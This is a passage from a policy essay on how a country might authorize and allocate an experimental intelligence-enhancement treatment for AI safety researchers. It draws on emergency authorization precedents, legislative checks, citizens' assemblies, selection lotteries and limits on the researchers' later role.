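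5. The FDA publishes its reasons, reviews the authorization periodically, and can change or revoke it.

In November 2020 Pfizer asked the FDA to authorize its Covid vaccine, and the agency agreed three weeks later. By then Pfizer had run a trial with about 44,000 people, so the quick authorization saved much more time on paperwork than on research. The FDA also authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some Covid patients in March 2020, but revoked the authorization in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

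People have reason to accept this procedure because a named official must publicly declare the emergency, and the permission is temporary, covers only certain products and patients, and is reviewed later. The time limit has been the easiest of these safeguards to lose. Under the 2004 law, each declaration expired after a year unless the secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit in 2013, and the declarations for Covid products outlasted the official public health emergency, which ended in May 2023.

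The FDA could not use this power for the clinic. Superintelligent AI is not a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, and a healthy researcher has no disease to treat. Congress would have to pass a new law that changes more than the list of threats.

Any time limit would have to apply to the enhanced researchers' role, because they would keep their new abilities after the authorization ended. For example, their access to a developer's unreleased models could lapse every six months unless an outside body renewed it. A vaccine's authorization can end without such a restriction because the people who have already had it are no danger to anyone.

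The HFEA has proposed something similar for new fertility treatments, with no emergency required. It would allow a treatment at named centres for a limited period, collect data, and then extend or revoke the permission. It also suggests regular reports to a parliamentary committee, so that the regulator does not seem to be "writing its own rules". But it would not use such trials for treatments with unacceptable safety risks, which might well include early brain editing.

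### What waiting would cost

Suppose the treatment is ready today, ordinary approval takes 18 months, emergency approval takes two months, and the enhanced researchers then need ten years to solve alignment. Emergency approval lets them finish 16 months sooner, which matters only if the disaster would otherwise arrive between the two possible finish dates. They would be too late for an earlier disaster under either procedure, and ordinary approval would be fast enough for a later one.

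Now suppose that a disaster will kill everyone unless the researchers finish first, and that it is equally likely to come in any month of the next 20 years. The chance that it falls within the 16 months is 16 in 240, or about 7%. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that the researchers will succeed favors haste. But a 7% risk of everyone dying would be a very large risk to take for a consultation, so the argument for haste is stronger than its critics might think.

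Asking the public early would avoid most of this delay. Denecke and Korpan's plan includes years of tests on animals and patients. If a citizens' assembly and a legislature did their work during those years, the public's decision could be ready before the treatment was.

### Who may declare the emergency

Many of the people who know most about the danger from AI would also like one of the twenty places. If they could declare the emergency, they could create the conditions for their own first access. But ignoring them would be just as foolish as giving them that power, since they may be right.

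American law handles a similar conflict fairly well. A vaccine manufacturer may apply for emergency authorization, but it can't declare the emergency. Safety researchers could likewise present their evidence to an official who decides whether to declare one. The law could also require anyone who formally advises that official to give up any claim to first access, which would make their advice more believable. AI developers should not make the declaration either, because many would have a commercial reason to deny that there was an emergency.

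An official may have her own motives, such as wanting enhanced researchers to work for her government. South Africa's constitution limits the abuse of emergency powers. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%. The courts can also rule on whether the emergency is valid.

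Even 21 days would be too long for first access, because surgeons could operate on all twenty patients before the legislature met. An emergency law could shorten hearings and let different bodies work at the same time, but the legislature should still have to vote before the first operation.

It would be better to agree on the rules before anyone declares an emergency. A committee of the US National Academies published an order of priority for Covid vaccines in October 2020, two months before a vaccine was available. Britain's Parliament gave ministers the power to permit mitochondrial donation seven years before it voted to use that power.

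A law passed in advance could specify who may declare an emergency, what evidence they need, how many people may be enhanced and what happens if the legislature can't agree. It should also require whoever declares one to explain how enhancement would help in the time left. If the official expected a disaster within two years and the enhanced researchers needed ten to help prevent it, there would be no reason to rush their surgery.

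If legislators write the law early, they might write a poor one, because they can't foresee what the treatment or the danger will look like. The law could expire every few years so that they have to reconsider it. An advantage of writing it early is that nobody would know yet who the candidates will be, since many of today's safety researchers may have retired or changed their minds by the time a treatment works.

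Money is not much of an obstacle. The Australian project received a grant of 460,000 Australian dollars, a small part of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend on enhancement in 2026. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen is open to supporting work that involves talking to the public and advocacy groups about their hopes and fears. The Fund could pay for a citizens' jury now, as long as neither the Fund nor its applicants wrote the question.

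### The twenty places under a divided procedure

Suppose a country gives each of the four decisions to a different body. A medical regulator first studies the intervention's trials in patients and decides that healthy adults may accept the risk of brain injury if the clinic promises lifelong care. It does not consider the claim that enhanced researchers will save the world.

The legislature decides who, if anyone, should go first. It asks a citizens' assembly for a recommendation, publishes a reply to it, and then holds a recorded vote. It might reserve all twenty places for safety researchers, reserve ten for them and open the rest to everyone, or refuse them any priority. Suppose it reserves all twenty for them.

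An independent panel then screens the two hundred applicants for medical fitness, research ability and honesty, with advice from people who know their work, and eighty pass. The panel's members have given up any claim to a place, and none works for an AI developer. They publish their criteria, give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals, as accountability for reasonableness requires.

Nobody knows which good researchers will become good enhanced ones, so a ranking of the eighty by the panel would probably mean little. A lottery would give each of them a one-in-four chance and leave nothing to gain from lobbying. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for some exploratory grants since 2013, drawing at random from the proposals that pass review. Estlund's objection to government by coin flip is weaker here, because the panel has already removed the applicants it thinks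 unsuitable.

A lottery would also help doctors learn what the treatment does. In 2008 Oregon had room in its public health insurance programme for only some of the people who wanted to join, so it drew names from a list of about 90,000. Economists later compared winners with losers to measure the insurance's effects. The clinic could compare its twenty patients with the sixty qualified applicants who lost the draw, if they agreed to take part.

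Drawing lots does not correct a biased pool, however. If forty of the eighty qualified applicants work for one developer, its employees can expect to get about ten of the twenty places. The panel would need to set a limit on winners from any one employer before the draw.

An outside body, ideally including other countries, decides what role the twenty will have. It might let them study alignment and publish their work, but require its approval before they train a large model. Until such a body exists, the law should keep them away from any project to build a superintelligence.

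Counting the volunteer, five separate parties can say no:

| Who can say no | What they decide | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | Whether to have the treatment | Pressure from colleagues or an employer, or a mistaken forecast about AI |
| The regulator | Intervention | Fear of AI leads it to accept weak evidence, or a clinic abroad ignores it |
| The legislature | Priority | Lobbying, a hurried vote, or no attention to people in other countries |
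| The panel and the lottery | Selection | Friends on the panel, or a pool dominated by one company |
| The outside body | Role | Governments never create it, or it can't enforce its limits |

Five checks are less safe than they sound, because each kind of mistake usually faces only one of them. The regulator, for example, won't notice that the panel has favoured its friends. A good plan, however, has to pass all five. If each of the four bodies wrongly refused one good plan in ten, and their mistakes were independent, about a third of good plans would fail.

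Adding more bodies would make that problem worse. Letting people challenge each decision where it is made would be more useful. For example, a court could hear complaints about the panel, and the regulator could be required to publish its evidence. The bodies should also avoid relying on the same few advisers. If one small group of safety researchers briefed all four, a mistake they shared could get past every check.

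The outside body should decide before the surgery what limits will apply afterwards. At that point, the volunteers still need its approval, and anyone who dislikes the limits can turn down her place. If it waited until after the surgery, it would have to negotiate with twenty people who had already been enhanced and might be much better at negotiating.
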